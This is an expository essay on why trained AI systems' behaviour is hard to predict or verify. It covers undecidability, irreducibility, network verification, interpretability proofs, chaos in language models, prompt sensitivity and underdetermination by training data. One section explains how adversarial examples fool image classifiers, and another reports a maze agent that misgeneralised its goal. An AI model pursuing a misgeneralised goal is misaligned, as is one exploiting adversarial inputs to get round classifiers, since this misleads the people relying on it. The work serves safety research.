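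Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that deciding whether a system behaves acceptably on every input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once. NP-hard roughly means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case.

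A language model can become part of such a system if it works in an open-ended loop with an external memory that can grow without limit. An agent that writes notes to files, reads them back and runs its own code would qualify if it had unlimited storage. Suppose a user asks this agent to test the even numbers above 2 one by one and to stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Each step is simple, but the agent will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is false. A mathematical proof could settle this case, but no single method can settle all cases like it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to such agents by treating the agent and its surroundings as one program, whose input is a task and a source of randomness and whose output is a record of everything that happens.

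Real agents have limited storage, and usually limited time and budgets, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the behaviour of a single finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too long to be practical. But a general AI could rewrite itself, so a guarantee of its safety would have to cover whatever it became, and no algorithm can provide this for every possible change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that AI cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe over time.

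That conclusion is too broad as a guide to what developers can check. They need a method that works for the systems they choose to build, not for every conceivable program, and they could forbid changes they cannot check. Gumbau Mezquita would say this gives up some generality. Großmann also doubts that anyone can guarantee an AI system's good behaviour, but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

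### A model told to contradict its forecast

The paradox of predictability, unlike the halting problem, can arise in a single short answer. Suppose a prompt tells a language model whether a forecaster expects it to answer "red" or "green", and instructs it to give the other word. If P is the forecast and x the rest of the prompt, the model's answer is f(x, P; w), and the forecast is correct only if P equals that answer. But if the model follows its instructions, it gives the other word whichever one P is, so neither forecast can be correct.

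The same problem arises when the forecaster gives a probability instead of a definite answer. The philosopher Amanda Askell describes a similar case in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy, but one of its subjects, Bob, defies it. If he sees that the machine gives an action a probability of at least 50 per cent, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower probability, he does. Under the squared penalty used in the first section, any forecast shown to Bob has an error of at least 0.25, which is no better than someone who knew nothing about him could do by always forecasting 50 per cent.

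The machine can still predict Bob with its usual accuracy if he does not see the forecast. Likewise, a forecaster who sees the word "red" in the finished prompt and privately writes down "green" will be right whenever the model obeys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out more generally in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that self-reference cannot stop one agent from predicting another, as long as the predictor keeps the forecast secret and has a bit more computing power than the agent it predicts.

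The problem can also arise without a forecaster, when a system is asked about its own answer. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines asking a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". The computer cannot truthfully answer yes or no, although any other computer could answer the same question about it. A chatbot that must answer this question in one word is in the same position.

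Keeping the forecast out of the prompt may not be enough if the model can work it out. In Scriven's original version of the paradox, the agent had the same information as the predictor and could repeat its calculation. Similarly, if a forecaster used a simple formula, a model that knew the formula and could run code might calculate the forecast and do the opposite. It could not do this if the forecaster ran an exact copy of the model on the same input, with the repeatable arithmetic described in the previous section. The copy would go through the same steps and give the same answer, so the model could not follow an instruction to do the opposite of the copy. The forecaster would always be right, but would have to run the model to get each forecast.

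## Whether behaviour can be worked out without running the system

Premise 3 is that the makers of a trained system have the information and the means to work out what it will do. They have the information, because they hold every weight. A remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 seems to imply that they have the means as well. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything.

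Turing (1950) answered a variant of this remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated what to expect or had done so in a hurry. He thought the opposite view relied on the fallacy that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Anyone who has learned long multiplication knows everything needed to find 7,919 × 6,841, but still has to do the calculation. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned a point about originating into one about surprise. But surprise is what matters for prediction, and a machine that originates nothing can still surprise people who have not worked out what follows from its design.

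Turing would have avoided his surprises if he had calculated more carefully. A neural network's developers could also calculate its answer by doing all its multiplications and additions themselves, but this would amount to running it by hand. Premise 3 would be more useful to them if there were a way to get the answer with less computation.

### Shortcuts in two simple systems

Some deterministic systems have a shortcut for working out their behaviour without running them, and others seem not to. The standard examples are cellular automata, which consist of a row of black and white cells and a rule that determines the next row from the current one.

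Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. Suppose the first row has a single black cell, and we want the colour of the cell 40 places to its right after 1,000 steps. Applying the rule to every cell in every row would take about a million updates, but a formula gives the answer directly. After t steps, the cell i places to the right has the colour

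C(t, (t + i)/2) mod 2

where 1 means black, 0 means white, and C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n. If t + i is odd, the cell is white.

The formula works because Rule 90 adds the two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. The pattern is therefore Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers coloured black. Each number counts the routes down from the top. A route that ends 40 places to the right after 1,000 steps must take 520 steps right and 480 left, so there are C(1000, 520) routes. This number has 300 digits, but nobody has to calculate it. According to a theorem by the mathematician Édouard Lucas, C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n:

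1000 = 1111101000
520 = 1000001000

Both 1s in the lower number have a 1 above them, so the cell is black. For the cell 42 places to the right, the lower number is 521, which is 1000001001 in binary. Its last digit has a 0 above it, so that cell is white. This method compares ten pairs of digits instead of running a million updates.

Rule 30 is almost as simple. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. From a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose centre column looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about that column. One is whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. Applying the rule directly takes about n² updates. Wolfram had found no pattern to exploit in the column using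 statistical tests and neural networks, and for many years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. He suspects that the rule is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding out what it does takes significantly less work than running it.

As of September 2026, nobody had settled whether Rule 30 has a shortcut. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the centre column never settles into a single colour, but left open whether it eventually repeats a longer sequence. Such repetition would provide an easy shortcut, so a proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut would also have to rule it out.

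Parts of the Rule 30 pattern are easy to predict. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives short formulas for diagonals parallel to the pattern's edge. For example, three tests of the kind used above for Rule 90 determine any cell on the eighth diagonal. But the centre column crosses onto a new diagonal at every step, and each diagonal needs its own formula, derived from the earlier ones. Whether a shortcut exists can therefore depend on which part of a system's behaviour one wants to predict.

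A shortcut may also exist for a long time before anyone finds it. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that the only way to reach the nth digit of π was to compute all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them.

There is no general proof that trained networks are irreducible, and engineers already use a partial shortcut for language models. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. This is faster than having the large model produce them one at a time, because many tokens are easy to predict. The large model still has to run, because nobody knows beforehand which predictions are wrong.

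### Running a copy

Even if a network were irreducible, its makers could still predict its behaviour perfectly by running an exact copy first, like the forecaster at the end of the previous section. Irreducibility only means that the prediction takes as much computation as the answer itself, which for a chatbot is usually a few seconds' worth.

Nguyen argues that the limits of prediction in AI come mainly from how hard the systems are to understand. For a single known input, running a copy of the network avoids this difficulty because it requires no understanding of the network.

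But the makers need the exact input beforehand, and they rarely have it because they do not know what users will type. An agent that works on a task for a week also takes in web pages, error messages and replies from colleagues. Some of these have not been written yet, and some will depend on what the agent does. To reproduce that week in advance, a copy would need a forecast of everything the agent will take in.

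Running the copy on every possible input would take too long. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁹ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens mentioned earlier. Even if each token had only ten sensible successors, there would still be about 10²⁰ sensible prompts, and testing a million a second would take about three million years.

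Turing described a much smaller program with the same problem. He had written it for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He could find any single reply by running the program, but running it on all of the roughly 10¹⁶ possible numbers, at two seconds each, would have taken more than 600 million years.

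The makers can therefore run a copy to find out what the system will do with a particular input, but not whether any input exists that would make it do a particular thing. Safety questions are often about whether such an input exists. For instance, a developer may want to know whether any prompt will make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Finding one such prompt proves that it can happen, but to prove that it can't, the developer has to rule out every possible prompt.

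### The difficulty of ruling out every input

Wolfram makes the same distinction for cellular automata. Running one forward for n steps from a row of n cells takes at most about n² updates. Finding a starting row that leads to a given result may require trying up to 2ⁿ rows, although running the rule quickly confirms a correct guess.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way. "Quick" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

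Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input, within stated limits, that leads to a given kind of output. Their result covers networks made of ReLUs, a common type of unit that passes on its sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this part of a network tests the example condition:

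1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, the only case that breaks the condition, and 1 in every other case. The network tests each condition this way and adds up the results, with some extra units to keep each input close to 0 or 1. A puzzle with 50 conditions becomes a network that can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A quick way to tell whether such a network can output 50 would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

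Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for NP-complete problems, but this was still unproved in late November, when *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) put the probability that they are right at 96 per cent. Aaronson had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 per cent after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, then raised it slightly after the models proved a related conjecture. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method, in which the exponent grows more slowly than n.

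The discovery does not make networks easier to check in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method does better than trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which are too large for any computer to store.

### Proofs that cover many inputs at once

An NP-complete problem is hard in the worst case, but many individual cases may be easy. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) makes the much stronger claim that there is no way to prove any general property of a large neural network across a set of inputs.

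Worden argues that engineers trust a device when tests support a simple theory of how it works, because the theory also covers cases they have not tested. He contrasts this with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right, because nothing connects them to the others. According to Worden, a theory of a neural network would be a similar catalogue of billions of weights, useful only for simulating the network on one input at a time.

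Researchers have, however, proved general properties of neural networks directly from their weights. Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks designed to advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers proved that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. Each proof covers every combination of inputs in that range, far more than anyone could test.

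Such proofs are possible because a ReLU has only two states. It is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find out whether it can reach a given output. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but calculating with ranges instead of single numbers often rules out most of them. Suppose a unit's sum is 2x − 3y + 1, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.2. The sum then lies between 0.4 and 3, so the unit is always on, and the software can ignore every combination in which it is off. The software splits the problem into cases only for units whose range includes both positive and negative sums.

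This field, called formal verification, now holds an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams tested their software on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Earlier editions included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the task was only to show that small changes to one particular picture would not change the label VGG-16 gave it. The Llama model described earlier has about 3,000 times as many weights.

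Apart from its size, a language model is hard to verify because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove. "Clear of conflict" is one of five possible outputs of the collision-avoidance networks, so it is easy to state that they must not produce it. Dangerous advice can take countless forms, and nobody has a formula that identifies them all. Developers could define "dangerous" as whatever a second network labels as dangerous, but a proof would then not cover dangerous texts that the second network misses.

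Some general statements about language models are still easy to prove, such as that a model limited to 1,000 tokens never produces a longer answer. Qin and colleagues' proofs about their text-generation engine, described earlier, also hold for every prompt. Worden's claim is therefore false as stated, but it is much closer to true for the content of a large model's answers, which is usually what people want to predict.

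### Understanding the mechanism

Worden also assumes that a list of weights has no simpler theory behind it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have found counterexamples in small networks. One resembles Worden's multiplication table but uses addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language-model-style network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the remainder is 37. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

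Nanda and colleagues found that the network had not stored the answers in a table. It adds numbers in roughly the way that a clock adds hours, by treating them as angles on a circle and combining the rotations. For two inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1, its highest possible value. In the example above, the wrong answer 38 would get 0.998 from the term with k = 1, almost as much as the right one. A term with k = 50 would give it −0.94, however, so combining several terms separates the right answer from its near misses.

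Anyone who knows the mechanism can predict the network's answer to an untried pair by doing the addition, without looking at the weights. But the description is only approximate. The network's actual scores differ slightly from the formula, and for some pair the difference might be large enough to change the answer.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to turn such descriptions into guarantees. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on every possible input, which means about 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof that uses the network's mechanism can be much shorter. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, much of the proof can be done by comparing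 numbers two at a time instead of checking every set of four.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for small transformers. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more accurate understanding allowed a higher guaranteed accuracy. The main difficulty came from the parts of the network's calculation that had no known pattern. A short proof has to assume that these parts all push towards the wrong answer at once, and the allowances for this add up from one step of the calculation to the next, so the guaranteed accuracy can fall well below the network's real accuracy.

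Proofs about a network's behaviour have saved only a modest amount of time over trying every input, even for some of the networks that researchers understand best. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that had learned to combine two reorderings of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Its proof took about a third as long as trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the trained networks.

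Researchers have also applied interpretability methods to much larger models, but without such guarantees. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. Parts of the same mechanism were also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic, so finding it gives some idea of what the model will do elsewhere. But the methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the researchers had to run the model on each prompt before they could explain its answer.

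## How small differences in the input change the output

A network's developers rarely know the exact input in advance, but they often know roughly what it will be, such as a complaint about a late parcel or a photograph of a road sign in the rain. Premise 3 could still hold if this rough knowledge were enough to predict the output, but that would require similar inputs to produce similar outputs. Even some very simple deterministic systems do not meet this requirement.

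### Sensitive dependence

The standard example is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into another such number. Starting from 0.2, it gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 0.9216, then 0.28901376, and so on. Suppose the true starting value is 0.2, but someone measures it as 0.2000001. Applying the rule repeatedly to both numbers gives these results:

| Step | From 0.2 | From 0.2000001 |
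|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6400000 | 0.6400002 |
| 10 | 0.14784 | 0.14793 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| 23 | 0.126 | 0.975 |

A forecast from the measured value is good for about 15 steps, poor at step 20 and useless at step 23. Yet the rule involves no randomness, and anyone can carry out every step exactly.

Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast a small gap grows. A gap of size d becomes roughly d × e^(λn) after n steps. For this rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the gap doubles per step on average, though the first three steps multiply it by 2.4, 1.12 and 3.37. A gap of 10⁻⁷ grows to the size of the whole range in about ln(10⁷)/ln 2 ≈ 23 steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately delays this by only about 3.3 steps. Roughly speaking, a system is chaotic if it has a positive exponent,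 stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle.

Chaos differs from the irreducibility in the previous section because this rule has a shortcut. The value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value. This formula gives step 1,000 directly if x₀ is known exactly, but no method can forecast step 30 from only the first seven digits of x₀. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 discovery of the same sensitivity in a simple model of moving air. This sensitivity limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however accurate the measurements are.

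### Whether trained networks are chaotic

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a letter submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*, that the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify rounding errors enough to produce different texts. They suggest that this makes a model's conversations unrepeatable and therefore somewhat lifelike. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers the indeterminism only apparent, but also compares networks to the weather, because both are deterministic systems that are extremely sensitive to their starting conditions.

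Neither paper measures this sensitivity in a trained network. Karelin and colleagues rely on other people's work. Havlík cites a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can have as much effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random ones. This finding concerns training rather than how a trained network responds to its input. The letter also proposes testing whether randomness plays a constructive role by checking whether removing it would change how the system behaves. Rounding noise seems to fail this test, because DeepSeek runs a leading model with the batch-invariant kernels described earlier.

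An experiment to support either paper would have to change a trained network's input very slightly and measure the gap between the original and altered runs at each step. If the network is chaotic, the gap should grow by a constant factor per step. Making the initial change ten times smaller should then delay the divergence by a fixed number of steps, as it does for the rule above.

A single pass through a network cannot be chaotic in the strict sense, because it ends after a fixed number of layers, from 6 to about 100 in language models. Farid therefore uses a finite-time exponent, the average rate at which a small difference grows over those layers. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) treats growth between two layers as characteristic of chaos, but the growth stops at the last layer.

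Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The capital of France is" in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. Apart from rounding effects, the model could magnify a tiny change in the numbers that represent its input by a factor of up to about 615 in one pass, an average growth of about 22 per cent in each of its 32 layers.

Most of the tiny changes that Islam and colleagues tried had no effect, because rounding removed them. A few caused sudden jumps in the network's final numbers. The researchers call this a chaotic regime and report amplification factors above a million, but they explain that these factors are so large because each is a small jump divided by a far smaller change in the input. The jumps matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. Near a tie the researchers had constructed, about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points on a very fine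 grid of inputs had different top tokens.

Small differences have more room to grow when a model generates text, because generation takes many passes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) ran a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on pairs of almost identical inputs. They added random changes with a total size of at most 0.0005 to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the two runs first produced the same text, while the gap between their internal numbers stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly diverged.

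Jaca and colleagues interpret this as chaos, but it lacks the steady growth seen in the rule above. They could not obtain a reliable overall exponent, because the text changes one whole token at a time. Choosing a token can also remove a difference between two runs, since runs that pick the same token add the same text to their input. When the researchers limited the model to looking back over a moderate number of tokens, the runs never diverged, because the altered prompt fell out of range before it could change a token. According to Farid, as of November 2026 nobody had measured the exponent of ordinary text generation.

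Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, did measure exponents, but in a modified form of generation. At each step, the software feeds back a probability-weighted average of all the tokens' lists of numbers instead of a single token, so small differences can survive from one step to the next. In a model with half a billion weights, the largest exponents were between 0.62 and 0.85 per step, depending on the prompt. At these rates a gap roughly doubles each step, as it does under the rule above. But only 6 to 15 per cent of the settings Jones tried for each prompt produced chaos. In most of the others, the model settled into repeating a short piece of text.

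The modified loop also amplifies rounding errors as the 2025 letter describes, but only at the chaotic settings. When Jones changed only the batch, 190 of 192 chaotic runs drifted apart, while 182 of 192 repeating runs stayed together. In ordinary greedy decoding, changing the batch altered only 2.3 per cent of a larger model's final answers to 256 school mathematics problems.

Jones also tested whether chaos in the modified loop is associated with mistakes in ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, accuracy was 7.1 points lower for prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after Jones controlled for the difficulty of each problem. Chaotic amplification can therefore occur in a language model's calculations, but there is only weak evidence that it governs ordinary answers.

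### Images that look the same to people

A network can respond very differently to two similar inputs without being chaotic. An image classifier makes a single pass, yet a small change to a picture can move it across the boundary between two labels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic account of such cases, called adversarial examples, about a decade ago. They found that changes too small for people to notice could make the best classifiers give wrong labels with high confidence. Other networks with different designs and training data often mislabelled the same altered pictures.

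Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed an explanation: networks behave almost linearly and have very many inputs. Suppose a classifier's score is a sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a number describing part of the picture. An attacker can raise x by a tiny amount ε wherever its weight is positive, and lower it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, for a total increase of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If all the weights are equally large, the total is 150,528 times the effect of changing one number. If each number is instead raised or lowered by ε at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is only about 388 times the effect of changing one number (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528).

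Random noise is much less likely to change the label a system gives a picture than an alteration designed to do so. A forecast of the system's behaviour based on ordinary pictures can therefore be right for ordinary users but badly wrong when someone is trying to fool the system.

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds such altered pictures to the training examples. Many other defences failed when attackers adapted to them, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that none yet combines practical robustness, guarantees and scalability. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labelled 93.6 per cent of normal pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. The robust model's accuracy fell to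 75.3 per cent under a standard attack that could change each colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the robust models averaged 73 per cent on normal pictures and 47 per cent under an attack half as strong.

Even a classifier that resists these attacks may not group pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers choose different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures for which it was one of the pair. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match a given person's choice, but none of the four did clearly better than the others.

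A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. So someone who predicts a classifier's label by looking at the picture will sometimes be wrong, even when other people would all see the same thing.

### Reworded prompts

Language models can also respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises several measurements. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning, for example through punctuation or spacing, could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Another study, with 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test cases, found that rewording the instructions changed the ranking of the models. For Llama 2 70B, released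 in 2023, the best and worst wordings were 45 points apart.

These are extreme results, mostly from models that are now several generations old. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two models with 7 billion weights by 6 to 10 points. Part of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and found that rigid scoring often marked correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning instead, results varied much less between prompts.

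*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what models say they would attend to first in a given situation, found no clear effect of wording in newer models. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword 285 prompts, discarded 23 rewordings that failed a quality check, and gave the rest to four models. None showed a statistically reliable change in how often it chose the priority the study was measuring.

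Individual answers can change even when the rate of correct answers is stable. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly under each of two wordings, it could still be right under one and wrong under the other for up to 40 per cent of the questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares different wordings of the same request. Even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording, and often nobody could predict which wording that would be. Testing one version of a question therefore gives a developer good but not conclusive evidence about how the model will answer another.

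### When approximate knowledge is enough

Approximate knowledge of the input is often enough to forecast what a network will do. Most tiny changes have no effect on the output, and many larger ones alter the wording of an answer but not its substance. Even a chaotic system can be forecast accurately for a while, and its averages can be easy to predict. For example, under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), almost every starting value between 0 and 1 gives a sequence that spends a third of its steps above 0.75 in the long run, so forecasting that share doesn't require a precise starting value.

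A network's makers usually cannot tell which small differences between two inputs will matter without running the network on both inputs. Therefore, although rough knowledge of an input is enough to predict the output in many cases, it is not enough in general.

A chatbot's makers can avoid this difficulty by running a copy of the model once they have the prompt. The error in the example of 0.2 and 0.2000001 came from a measurement, but a computer can store a prompt exactly because it is a finite string of characters, so the model's sensitivity does not matter. Physical inputs are harder to reproduce. A self-driving car's camera will never record exactly the same view of a junction twice, so a test drive can only show how the car responds to a similar picture.

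## Why the training data do not settle behaviour on new inputs

Premise 4, that the training data settle what a trained system does, is false. If it were true, people could forecast a system's behaviour from its training data, without running a copy or studying the weights. A very small example shows why the data are not enough.

### Four functions that fit the same data

Suppose a program has to learn to answer yes (1) or no (0) from two yes/no features, which always agree in the training examples. The examples show that (0, 0) should give 0 and that (1, 1) should give 1, but they never include (0, 1) or (1, 0). Exactly four functions fit them perfectly:

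| Input | AND | OR | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), new | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0), new | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom two rows contain every possible pair of answers to the new inputs, so the training data rule out none of them.

The cow on the beach from the first section is a similar case. The first feature is a cow's shape, the second is a grassy background, and the output is the label "cow". If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass and no other picture showed any grass, a classifier could have learned to respond to the shape alone, the grass alone, both together, or either one. All four rules would label every training picture correctly, but only the shape rule would be right about both a cow on a beach and an empty meadow.

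The number of functions that fit the training data doubles with each unseen input, because that input can have either answer, whatever the answers to the others. So k unseen inputs leave 2ᵏ fitting functions. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A training set with a million different ones leaves 48,576 unseen, so 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions fit it, a number with 14,623 digits.

More data help only if the remaining functions give different outputs on them. A million more pictures of cows in meadows would rule out none of the four functions above, while one correctly labelled picture of a cow on a beach would rule out both AND and the second feature.

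### Goodman's riddle and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

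"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start from. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Goodman thought we are right to prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in so many past predictions. Philosophers still dispute this answer, but the emeralds alone do not justify the preference. Someone predicting a system's behaviour from its past conduct alone has the same difficulty.

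David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, is a related result about learning methods. If every possible function is equally likely to be the true one, and errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set, then all learning methods have the same average error. With yes/no answers, half of the functions that fit the training data give 1 for any particular new input and half give 0, so either answer is right for half of them. In the example above, a method that always chooses AND gets both new inputs right if the true function is AND, neither right if it is OR, and one right if it is either single feature. It averages one right out of two, the same as random guessing.

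Learning can still work, because the theorem's assumption that all functions are equally likely is very unrealistic. Nearly all possible functions have no pattern, like a table filled in by tossing coins. If the world were like that, seeing a million green emeralds would give us no reason to expect the next one to be green. Real tasks are much more regular: two photographs that differ in only a few pixels, for example, almost always show the same animal. A learning method that exploits such regularities does well on real tasks, and its failures on patternless ones hardly matter.

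### How a learning method chooses

More than one function can fit the same training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines inductive biases as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given dataset. In a neural network, these include its design, starting weights and training procedure. No single bias suits every task. Teney and colleagues point out that a classifier should recognise birds by their shape rather than the background, but may do better to recognise traffic signs by their colour.

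*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a bias in an experiment much like the four-function example. The researchers trained a network to steer through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The network went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training and been rewarded equally, so the preference for colour must have come from the learning method.

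A consistent bias helps with forecasting, because a network trained in the same way will probably learn the same rule. But the bias is hard to infer from the network's design. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

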